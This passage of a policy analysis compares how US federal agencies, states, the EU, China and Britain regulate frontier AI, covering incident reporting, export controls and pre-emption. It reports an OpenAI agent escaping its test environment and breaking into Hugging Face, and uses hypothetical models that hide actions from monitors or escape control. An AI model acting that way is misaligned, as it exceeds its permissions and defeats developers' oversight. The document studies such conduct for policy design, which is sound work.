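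The table follows the hacking model through six stages. A power that officials may choose not to use still leaves a coverage gap.

| Stage | Closest existing federal power | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The President can demand information for national defence | Safety precautions during training |
| Testing | A Commerce Department centre tests models by agreement | Developers who refuse |
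| Securing the model | Export controls | Theft and misuse inside the country |
| Use inside the company | The FTC can demand information for industry studies | Limits on what the company does with the model |
| Release | The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and sector regulators can act on products in their fields | Most dangers that come from the model and not from one product |
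| Incidents | Sectoral reporting duties | Accidents outside every sector |

The government's best tool for overseeing training is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act that required developers to report on their training runs, the security of their models and their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act also lets presidents allocate scarce goods, so in theory they could reserve computer chips for developers that meet safety conditions. The institute thought this unlikely because no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

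Testing depends on the developer's consent. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Google, Microsoft and xAI joined its early-access programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for assessing the national-security risks of frontier models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out requiring developers to get a licence before release.

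CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework in August but had not published it in September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The government may well test the hacking model, but no agency has a clear power to require testing if the developer refuses.

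A finished model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies it can run the model with enough computing power. Export controls are the strongest existing power at this stage. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual rulemaking. According to Mills, the department sent Anthropic one in June 2026 requiring licences to export the Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States has applied export controls directly to model weights.

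The letter used a trade power to deal with a safety fault, but that power doesn't cover domestic use, so an American customer could still use the same faulty model. Export controls also generally don't cover software that its developer has already published openly, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that trying to prevent such publication could violate constitutional free speech protections.

A developer can use the hacking model before selling anything, for example to write code for the next model. The FDA then has no medical product to review, and the FTC has no customer to protect. The FTC can demand information for an industry study even if it suspects no wrongdoing, but a study doesn't impose any precautions. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation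 that would require such disclosure regularly.

More regulators can get involved once a developer releases a model. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In past data security cases, most companies settled and agreed to outside audits. The FTC has also made some companies delete models built with illegally collected data. The Institute for Law & AI thought the FTC might be able to treat the careless release of a model as unfair, but it cited commentators who called this power an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

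Sector regulators are better placed to regulate AI once a product reaches their field. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied AI in aircraft and air traffic control. It found that the Federal Aviation Administration generally had enough authority already, although its rules on software assurance, testing and pilot licensing needed updating. CSET concluded that relying on existing agencies is the most effective approach, at least in the near term, because they regulate virtually every sector in which people may use AI. This is good evidence for regulating uses of AI by sector, but it doesn't cover the stages before a model is built into a product such as an aircraft.

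After an accident, the duty to report depends on the kind of harm. A manufacturer must tell the FDA if a medical device may have caused a death, and a bank must tell its regulator about a serious computer failure. Neither duty applies if an AI agent breaks into an outside company during a test, as an OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face. Breaking into computers is a federal crime, but generally only for someone who acts knowingly or intentionally, and criminal law doesn't tell developers how to contain a model. California's and New York's frontier laws fill part of this gap. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted federal law to fill more of it because of the Hugging Face incident.

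Separate reporting can also hide a pattern. Suppose a fault in the model causes one dangerous error in every 100,000 tasks, and a typical customer runs 50,000 tasks a year. Each customer will see the error about once every two years and may reasonably treat it as a one-off. If the model has 2,000 such customers in different sectors, it makes about 1,000 dangerous errors a year, but each sectoral regulator sees only a fraction of them.

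A general law can leave gaps too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* scores several regimes, including the EU's AI Act, on how fully they cover each part of an AI system. They average 2.3 for the model but only 0.8 for the actions of AI agents. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system in an Indian clinic can order a confirmatory test without asking a human. The system complies with India's medical device rules and would also comply with the AI Act, because neither defines when someone may hand such a decision to software.

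### What twenty other jurisdictions have written

The American gaps might be peculiar to one country. Schwab and colleagues provide a much wider check. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for provisions on four subjects:

- assessing large-scale risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
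- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers covered guidance, strategies and bills as well as laws in force, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

The data cover 101 instruments containing 382 provisions, 97 of them in sectoral instruments. Only 25 of those 97 apply to the provider of an AI system or model. Four of the 25 involve evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of those four is enforceable. Britain's twelve binding provisions in the data, for instance, are all in its statutes on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

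Lawmakers also chose the triggers for sectoral reporting duties with older problems in mind. If an AI failure involves no leak of personal data, no service outage and no suspicious payment, the law may not require anyone to report it, however serious it is.

Most of the 127 prohibitions in the sample would not apply to the hacking model until someone misused it, because 90 of them forbid a use. Another 24 forbid a capability, which an inspector can test for before release, but none of these covers a capability for cyberattacks.

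Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. South Korea may be an exception, because their detailed findings list Article 30 of its AI Framework Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. Even counting South Korea, only two of the twenty jurisdictions impose such a duty.

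The study covers places that host no frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. Governments with no such company to regulate have less reason to write duties for one, which partly explains the low numbers. The study also excludes defence and national security, and it records what texts require rather than what companies do.

Given these limits, the study is weak evidence of how strictly governments treat AI in practice, though it is better evidence of what sectoral duties cover. Ten jurisdictions used sectoral instruments, in fields from finance to elections, but none of those instruments contains an enforceable duty to evaluate the underlying model.

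### Are models the wrong thing to regulate?

Some scholars think lawmakers should mostly leave this gap unfilled. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. They start with older, task-specific systems, such as programs that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants. These programs all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one law can sensibly address them all.

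A general-purpose model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and fix computer code. These uses raise questions about suitable content, client confidentiality and security flaws, respectively. A rule for the model has to ignore the details that make each use risky. It can only rely on technical properties, such as the amount of computation used in training, so it covers many uses without addressing any in depth.

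Technical thresholds can also miss harmful systems and include harmless ones. A computation threshold may miss a program that spreads misinformation but uses little computation, and may include a climate model. Developers can also redesign their systems to stay below the threshold, and Wang and colleagues point to very capable models that needed much less computation than earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues are also sceptical about testing. An evaluator can check a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays with known diagnoses and counting its mistakes. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, and its behaviour changes when customers adapt it or word their requests differently. They therefore prefer rules for how models are used and the consequences of that use, and barriers outside the AI industry. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory,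 so governments can screen DNA orders and license researchers who handle dangerous organisms.

These arguments work well against a law that tries to address every harm at the model level, but less well against one that covers only a few severe dangers and leaves children's stories and contracts to other law. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers only when rules about uses are impractical, when the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits of regulating outweigh the costs. They give catastrophic harms, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, as a reason to act in advance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much model-level law to have.

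Legislatures can also use computation as a first filter instead of the whole test. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception. South Korea's threshold is ten times as high, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. Both approaches reduce the number of harmless models that the law covers. Korea's law does not cover a dangerous model below the threshold, while the EU can designate such a model once somebody notices it.

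Frontier models are easier to regulate directly than through their uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training them takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governments can concentrate on five to ten companies. A regulator that oversaw only uses would have to monitor many thousands of those companies' customers. This advantage will shrink if training a dangerous model becomes cheap.

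The objection to testing applies less to dangerous capabilities than to ordinary performance. An evaluator doesn't need to reproduce typical use to learn whether a model can break into networks, because one successful break-in on a realistic test network shows that it can. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with better tools might succeed with the same model. Such tests can therefore justify precautions more readily than a conclusion that the model is safe.

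Barriers outside the AI industry also work better for some dangers than for others. Someone who gets AI help with a pathogen still has to obtain materials, but a cyberattack may require only a computer. Wang and colleagues note that the law rarely holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. The comparison is fair for many misuses of AI, but it doesn't cover cases in which a model breaks into another company's systems while its developer is testing it.

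### Genetic engineering and the agencies of 1986

The United States has already tried regulating a general technology through existing agencies. In June 1986 President Reagan approved the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which a White House statement called "a comprehensive regulatory policy" (Reagan Library, 1986). The framework created no new statute. It assigned risks to plants to the Department of Agriculture (USDA), pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and food and animal feed to the FDA. Hoffmann (1989) notes that the government first proposed a board with powers of supervision and review, but settled for a committee that could only coordinate.

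The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) described its definitions of "new organism" and "pathogen" as critical because they determined which organisms received close review. In the panel discussion *Enforcement of Regulations* (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989), the lawyer Edward Lee Rogers questioned whether the distinction between pathogens and other organisms was a practical basis for choosing the level of review.

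USDA's definition of what it can regulate caused the clearest trouble. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the department can regulate an engineered organism that contains genetic material from a plant pest, or one that USDA finds is a pest or likely to pose a plant-pest risk. Early engineers often inserted new genes using a bacterium that infects plants, so their crops met the definition. Later methods left no pest DNA behind, so crops made with them did not meet the genetic-material test.

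In 2011 USDA told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that its herbicide-resistant Kentucky bluegrass fell outside the biotechnology rules because Scotts had inserted the new genes with a "gene gun" and used no DNA from plant pests. USDA had regulated an earlier Scotts grass that resisted the same herbicide and had spread beyond its test fields in Oregon. The two grasses raised similar concerns about weeds, but only the earlier one contained the plant-pest DNA that triggered review. In 2016 USDA decided that a mushroom edited to resist browning was also outside its rules, though few people would be concerned about its escape.

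Engineered animals came under review more often, but under laws that fitted them badly. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon by treating its inserted DNA as an animal drug, and approved it in 2015. In 2003 the agency had declined to regulate GloFish, a fluorescent aquarium fish, partly because people don't eat it. In 2017 responsibility for mosquitoes engineered to shrink the mosquito population moved from the FDA to the EPA, which regulates them as pesticides.

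The government revised the framework in 1992 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*. Thirty years after the original, the White House's *Update to the Coordinated Framework* still had to clarify which agency did what. In 2020 USDA adopted a rule that exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now "escape any oversight". A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024, so USDA went back to the plant-pest definition.

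USDA is now looking for a replacement. In May 2026 it asked the public how it should regulate engineered organisms, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). Mondaq's *USDA RFI Seeks Input on Regulatory Considerations* (2026) quotes the department's admission that its rules "do not take clear notice of substantial advances in biotechnology". Forty years after the framework began, Congress has not passed a general biotechnology statute.

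The same request also offers some support for relying on existing agencies. USDA said its reviews had not revealed "a materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants and microorganisms. If engineered organisms are no riskier than ordinary ones, the gaps in the framework may have done little harm, and a general statute written in 1986 might have needlessly burdened a useful industry.

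Under the Plant Protection Act, USDA reviews engineered crops for plant-pest risk. In August 2026 it released from regulation a Monsanto corn that resists several herbicides, according to *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Multiple Herbicide Resistance* (2026), an announcement by APHIS, the department's plant and animal health service. Once APHIS had found that the corn was not a plant pest, it had no authority under the act to keep regulating it, whatever the corn's effect on how much weedkiller farmers use.

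The history also complicates the case against technical triggers. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be just as risky. But American developers could also avoid review by changing technique, under a plant-health law that Congress had not written for genetic engineering. USDA relied on this existing law and still ended up with a technical proxy, one suited to an older problem, and it needed a legally sound new rule to replace that proxy.

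If a legislature relies on sectoral law for AI, its definitions could go out of date in the same way, and it would have less time to notice. A new crop usually goes through years of field trials and then spreads as farmers buy the seed, whereas a developer can release a new model to customers in every sector on the same day.

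## Are governments without a general AI law moving toward common rules?

The United States, China and Britain all regulate AI without a general AI law. Each has been adding separate rules for several years, so they are an ongoing test of whether such rules become more alike. Some have, mostly where one legislature copied another or a single agency wrote all the rules. The rules differ most in which harms they cover.

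### Two states, nearly one text

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, a stronger bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, the assessments cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, a stage at which federal agencies have little power.

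New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill tied its definition of a safety incident to harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage, and it banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Technology companies pressed for changes, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on terms much closer to California's. She called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The legislature then replaced the original article with a new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

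| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, unless they show that theirs is an exception, and of models the Commission designates |
| What harm counts | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
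| How fast developers must report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Testing | No set tests; large developers publish their methods and summarise their results | The same | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports | AI Office |

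The terrorism treaties used the same procedures even though governments kept disputing the definition of terrorism. By contrast, New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*) but set a much shorter deadline for reporting one.

This definition was probably easy to copy because, unlike a definition of "operator", it doesn't determine who pays. In both states the duties fall on the same few developers, who have less work to do under a single definition.

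New York also gave up its ban on dangerous releases in the process. The two laws are alike because one state copied the other under industry pressure, much as states copied Virginia's privacy law, so their similarity is weak evidence that the rules work. By June 2026, Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

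California and New York have in effect begun with narrow laws that apply to AI models across sectors, while sectoral law develops alongside them. Neither law fits the plan of starting with sectors, because both apply to a model whatever field its customers work in. They are also far from being codes, because they cover a few developers and a few extreme harms and leave hiring tools, medical devices and everyday accidents to other law.

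### When must a developer report?

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

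The EU defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition mostly requires harm to have already happened, while the American clause on deception can apply before anyone is hurt.

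Three invented incidents show how far apart the definitions are. The developer in each is large enough for all three laws to cover it.

| Incident | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a patient the wrong dose, and the patient dies | No report | No report | 10 days |
| A model hides its actions from the developer's monitors during ordinary work and greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, but harms nobody | 15 days | 72 hours | Probably no report |
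| A model escapes its developer's control and permanently wrecks a power station, causing $300 million in damage but no injuries | Probably no report | Probably no report | 2 days |

The EU's rule covers smaller harms, and the American rule covers some earlier warnings. Neither is stricter in every case, so a drafter could not create a single rule by choosing the stricter one. Combining them would require developers to report more than any of these laws requires today.

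The best-known accident of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, might not have met the American definition. Nobody was reported injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception could still apply, and that would depend on whether the agent deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke and how much the episode increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers wrote both state laws before the accident and could now add unauthorised access to outside systems to the definition.

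Another difficulty is how to count incidents. Suppose one fault in a model injures sixty people over a year, each through a different company's product. The American definition of catastrophic risk requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so sixty separate accidents might never qualify. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem when repeated failures of one model should count as one incident. For a general-purpose model, this question may matter more than the reporting deadline, because the law may not require anyone to report the pattern at all.

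A general law doesn't guarantee that incident reports end up in one place. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while providers of the most powerful models report to the AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. New York will go a little further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Department of Financial Services can pass reports to other government bodies and must publish an annual report from 2028.

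Most other governments don't yet have incident-reporting rules whose definitions could conflict. In 78 of the 105 records on serious incident reporting in Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions, the researchers looked for a provision and found none. The other 27 describe provisions that require or recommend some kind of report. These countries could still adopt a common form before settling on their own versions. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to models they could borrow from public health, finance and nuclear safety, which have decades of experience in deciding which incidents to pass up to higher authorities.

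### Ceilings and floors

Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule or add to them. A federal ceiling displaces stricter state rules, while a federal floor leaves them in force.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. California's deadline would shrink from fifteen days to seven whether the federal rule was a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. New York would keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but a ceiling would extend it to seven days. Under a floor, a company operating in both states would probably send every report within 72 hours, so the strictest state's deadline would in effect apply nationally. Companies therefore have good reason to prefer a ceiling, and safety groups have good reason to prefer a floor.

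President Trump first tried to restrain the states without a new federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considered burdensome, and it threatened part of the states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

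The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use, Roll Call reported. For large developers, it used the states' own thresholds of $500 million in revenue, more than 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The sponsors and the states largely agreed on what frontier developers should do, but they disagreed over whether a state could later require more, which the bill would have prevented. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the current floor "into a federal ceiling".

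The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, give rule-making powers to an under secretary of commerce, and require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Its sponsors wanted "a uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

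According to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan, the new bill displaced state law only on the catastrophic risks it addressed, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This limit won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft. But it did little to save SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both cover catastrophic risk.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would have given developers a general duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators disagreed about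 who should run the safety tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that month asking for mandatory federal standards and a floor. They said Congress should not remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

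### Three bills and an accord

The next proposals would leave stricter state laws in place. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The draft text followed on 2 December.

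By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
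| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | To meet the government's safety standards | The government's approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. But apart from an emergency power to halt a model, most of it would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, most duties would begin in the second half of 2028.

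Hashim and colleagues call the retreat from pre-emption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The summer's accidents probably contributed by making it harder to argue that states should do less. The retreat may lose Republican support. Obernolte, the leading Republican sponsor in July, is still talking to Trahan but has not formally signed on to the revised bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again.

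A federal floor would give every state the same minimum but would not unify American law, since New York could keep its shorter deadline. A floor may still be more useful than a ceiling to a country that wants to learn before it writes a code, because states could keep trying stricter rules.

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have meanwhile agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The news site AiSeek reported in *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) that the administration had also made incident reports compulsory on 9 October, without specifying penalties. If so, the rule may not last, since President Biden's reporting order lasted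 only 15 months.

### China's register of algorithms

China has regulated AI one technique at a time. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued three main sets of rules with other agencies, reusing its regulatory tools each time.

| Rules on | In force since | New tool | Tools carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or assign delivery drivers | March 2022 | A government register of algorithms | Security assessments, from a 2018 rule on online services that can sway public opinion |
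| "Deep synthesis", meaning AI-made or altered text, images, sound and video | January 2023 | Labels on content that could mislead people | The register and security assessments |
| Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 | Duties on training data | The register, security assessments and labels |

A company that built an app for making realistic videos and recommending them to viewers would fall under all three regulations and use the same register for each. Supporters of gradual law-making hope for this kind of reuse. A further regulation in September 2025 made the labelling duties more detailed, requiring hidden labels in a file's data as well as some visible ones. The EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, so two very different political systems have adopted a similar technical measure.

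The Chinese rules have less in common in how they assign responsibility. The deep synthesis rules set separate duties for the company that offers a service and the "technical supporter" that supplies the technology. The generative AI rules call anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public a "provider", including a company that offers it through a programming interface. The firm that supplied the video app's model could therefore have a different legal role under each regulation.

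China's experience only weakly supports starting with sectors. One agency led all three sets of rules, so it had good reason to reuse its own register. No single agency writes the rules for both hospitals and lending. China's rules are also not sectoral in the usual sense, since a hospital and a shop that offer the public the same kind of chatbot come under the same regulation.

Most of the risks listed in China's technical standard for generative AI concern illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination, and violations of people's rights. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, but a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The generative AI rules don't apply to research or internal company use that offers no service to the Chinese public. Official guidance from 2024 and 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it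 isn't binding.

China has considered a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and Chinese scholars published at least two model texts. The 2025 plan no longer listed a specific AI law and mentioned only legislation for AI's healthy development. The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and strengthen safety oversight, but sets out few duties for developers.

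China's environmental code shows that its leaders can unify a field of law when they want to. For AI, they seem to prefer regulations that an agency can write in months and revise as the technology changes.

### Britain's five principles

Britain has come closest to the plan of letting sectoral regulators go first. A government white paper in March 2023 gave them five principles to apply in their own fields:

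- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- a way to contest decisions and obtain redress.

The white paper described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and left regulators to work out what these meant in practice. It proposed no new statute. The government expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but in 2024 it decided to wait and see whether the duty was needed.

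The approach has produced plans, guidance and trials. The main regulators published their AI strategies in 2024. The medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a scheme for testing medical AI under supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority let firms try out AI with its help and said it planned no extra rules for AI. The approach suits fields that already have strong regulators. For example, a bank that treats customers unfairly breaches existing financial rules, whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

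Regulators can share the five principles and still apply different rules. A medical regulator might take fairness to mean equal accuracy across groups of patients, while a financial regulator might take it to mean a reasonable outcome for each borrower. Both could be right, but a developer that supplied both fields would learn little about one regulator's requirements from the other's. The white paper also gives no one the power to issue orders, whereas safety inspectors can issue them under the general duties of 1974.

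In January 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X under the Online Safety Act because people were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. But the act covers services such as social networks and search engines, and Ofcom explained that some stand-alone chatbots fell outside it. This gap was an accident of drafting, and the government promised to bring those chatbots under the act, much as earlier Parliaments passed a statute for each new danger in the factories.

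Ministers have also promised a law on frontier models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found no binding British provision that did so. Britain has 44 provisions in their data, among the most of any jurisdiction, but only two concern serious incidents. Three of Israel's eight provisions concern incidents.

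Britain's AI Security Institute has partly made up for the lack of a general AI law. It tests frontier models, and its published account of agents acting without permission gave other governments evidence they would not otherwise have had. But it tests with the developers' consent, so Britain may understand frontier models better than most countries do while having almost no power over their developers.

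### The same words in two offices

The laws in California, New York and the EU are already similar enough that a developer operating in all three places can write one safety framework, keep one record of incidents and reuse many of its test results. All three laws apply directly to developers of the most powerful models, as the federal bills would. Britain's sectoral regulators have had common principles for more than three years but have produced no comparable duty for these developers.

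The developer still has to decide separately whether each incident is reportable. The American and European definitions began with different purposes, since the states wanted to prevent catastrophes while the EU adapted a rule from product safety. Forms, deadlines and officials' work now depend on each definition, which will make both harder to change.

California and New York may interpret the same statutory words differently. From January 2027, California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator will both apply the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The New York law also gives its regulator power to make rules. If a developer reports that a model has misled its monitors, one office may treat the episode as serious while the other dismisses it. Neither has to follow the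 other's interpretation, and a federal regulator with its own minimum standard would add a third interpretation.

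## Which legal designs make later codification easier?

A legislature that isn't ready to write an AI code will still pass other AI laws, and those laws affect how hard the code will be to write. Lawmakers have several options between purely sectoral law and a full code. They can pass a residual law for dangers that no sectoral law covers, give all regulators the same procedures, or rely on an unofficial statement of principles that courts may adopt. They can also combine a narrow law on frontier developers with sectoral laws on how AI is used. The United States has decades of experience with all but the last of these.

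### A law for whatever is left over

Between 1953 and 1960, Congress passed separate safety statutes for flammable fabrics, household refrigerators and hazardous substances. The refrigerator statute required doors that a trapped child could open from the inside. In 1967 Congress set up a temporary commission to study what such laws missed. Its chairman told senators in June 1970 that about 350 categories of household product had little or no regulation, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970). The kind of glass used in sliding doors injured about 150,000 people a year, and safety glass would have prevented most of these injuries.

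In 1972, Congress passed the *Consumer Product Safety Act* rather than another separate statute, on glass doors. The Act applies to any article that consumers use at home, at school or for recreation, unless the article is on a list of exclusions. It created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which also took over administration of the older statutes.

| Product | Which federal agency can act on a dangerous design | Why |
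|---|---|---|
| Sliding glass door | CPSC | It is an article for the home, and no exclusion applies |
| Nightwear that burns easily | CPSC, under the older fabrics statute | The 1972 Act kept that statute in force and gave it priority |
| Sleeping pills | FDA | The list excludes drugs |
| Infant carrier | CPSC, or the road safety agency when a parent uses it as a car seat | The list excludes motor vehicle equipment |
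| Cigarettes | None until 2009, then the FDA | The list excludes tobacco |
| Handgun that fires when dropped | None can order a recall | The list excludes firearms |

*Navigating the Definition of Consumer Product* (2019), a law-firm note, names a federal agency for each kind of excluded product, including the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives for guns. But that bureau mainly licenses dealers and controls sales, so excluding guns still leaves a coverage gap. In 1976 Congress also stopped the CPSC from using the older statutes to regulate tobacco and most firearms products (bill file, Gerald R. Ford Library, 1976).

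The 1972 Act also excludes some risks rather than whole products. The CPSC may not act on a risk that workplace, nuclear or clean air law could reduce "to a sufficient extent", but it may act on the same product's other risks. This is the better design for AI law. If a residual AI law excluded medical devices, it would not cover a hospital product built on the hacking model. If it excluded only risks that the FDA can adequately reduce, the FDA would deal with wrong doses and the residual regulator could deal with hacking.

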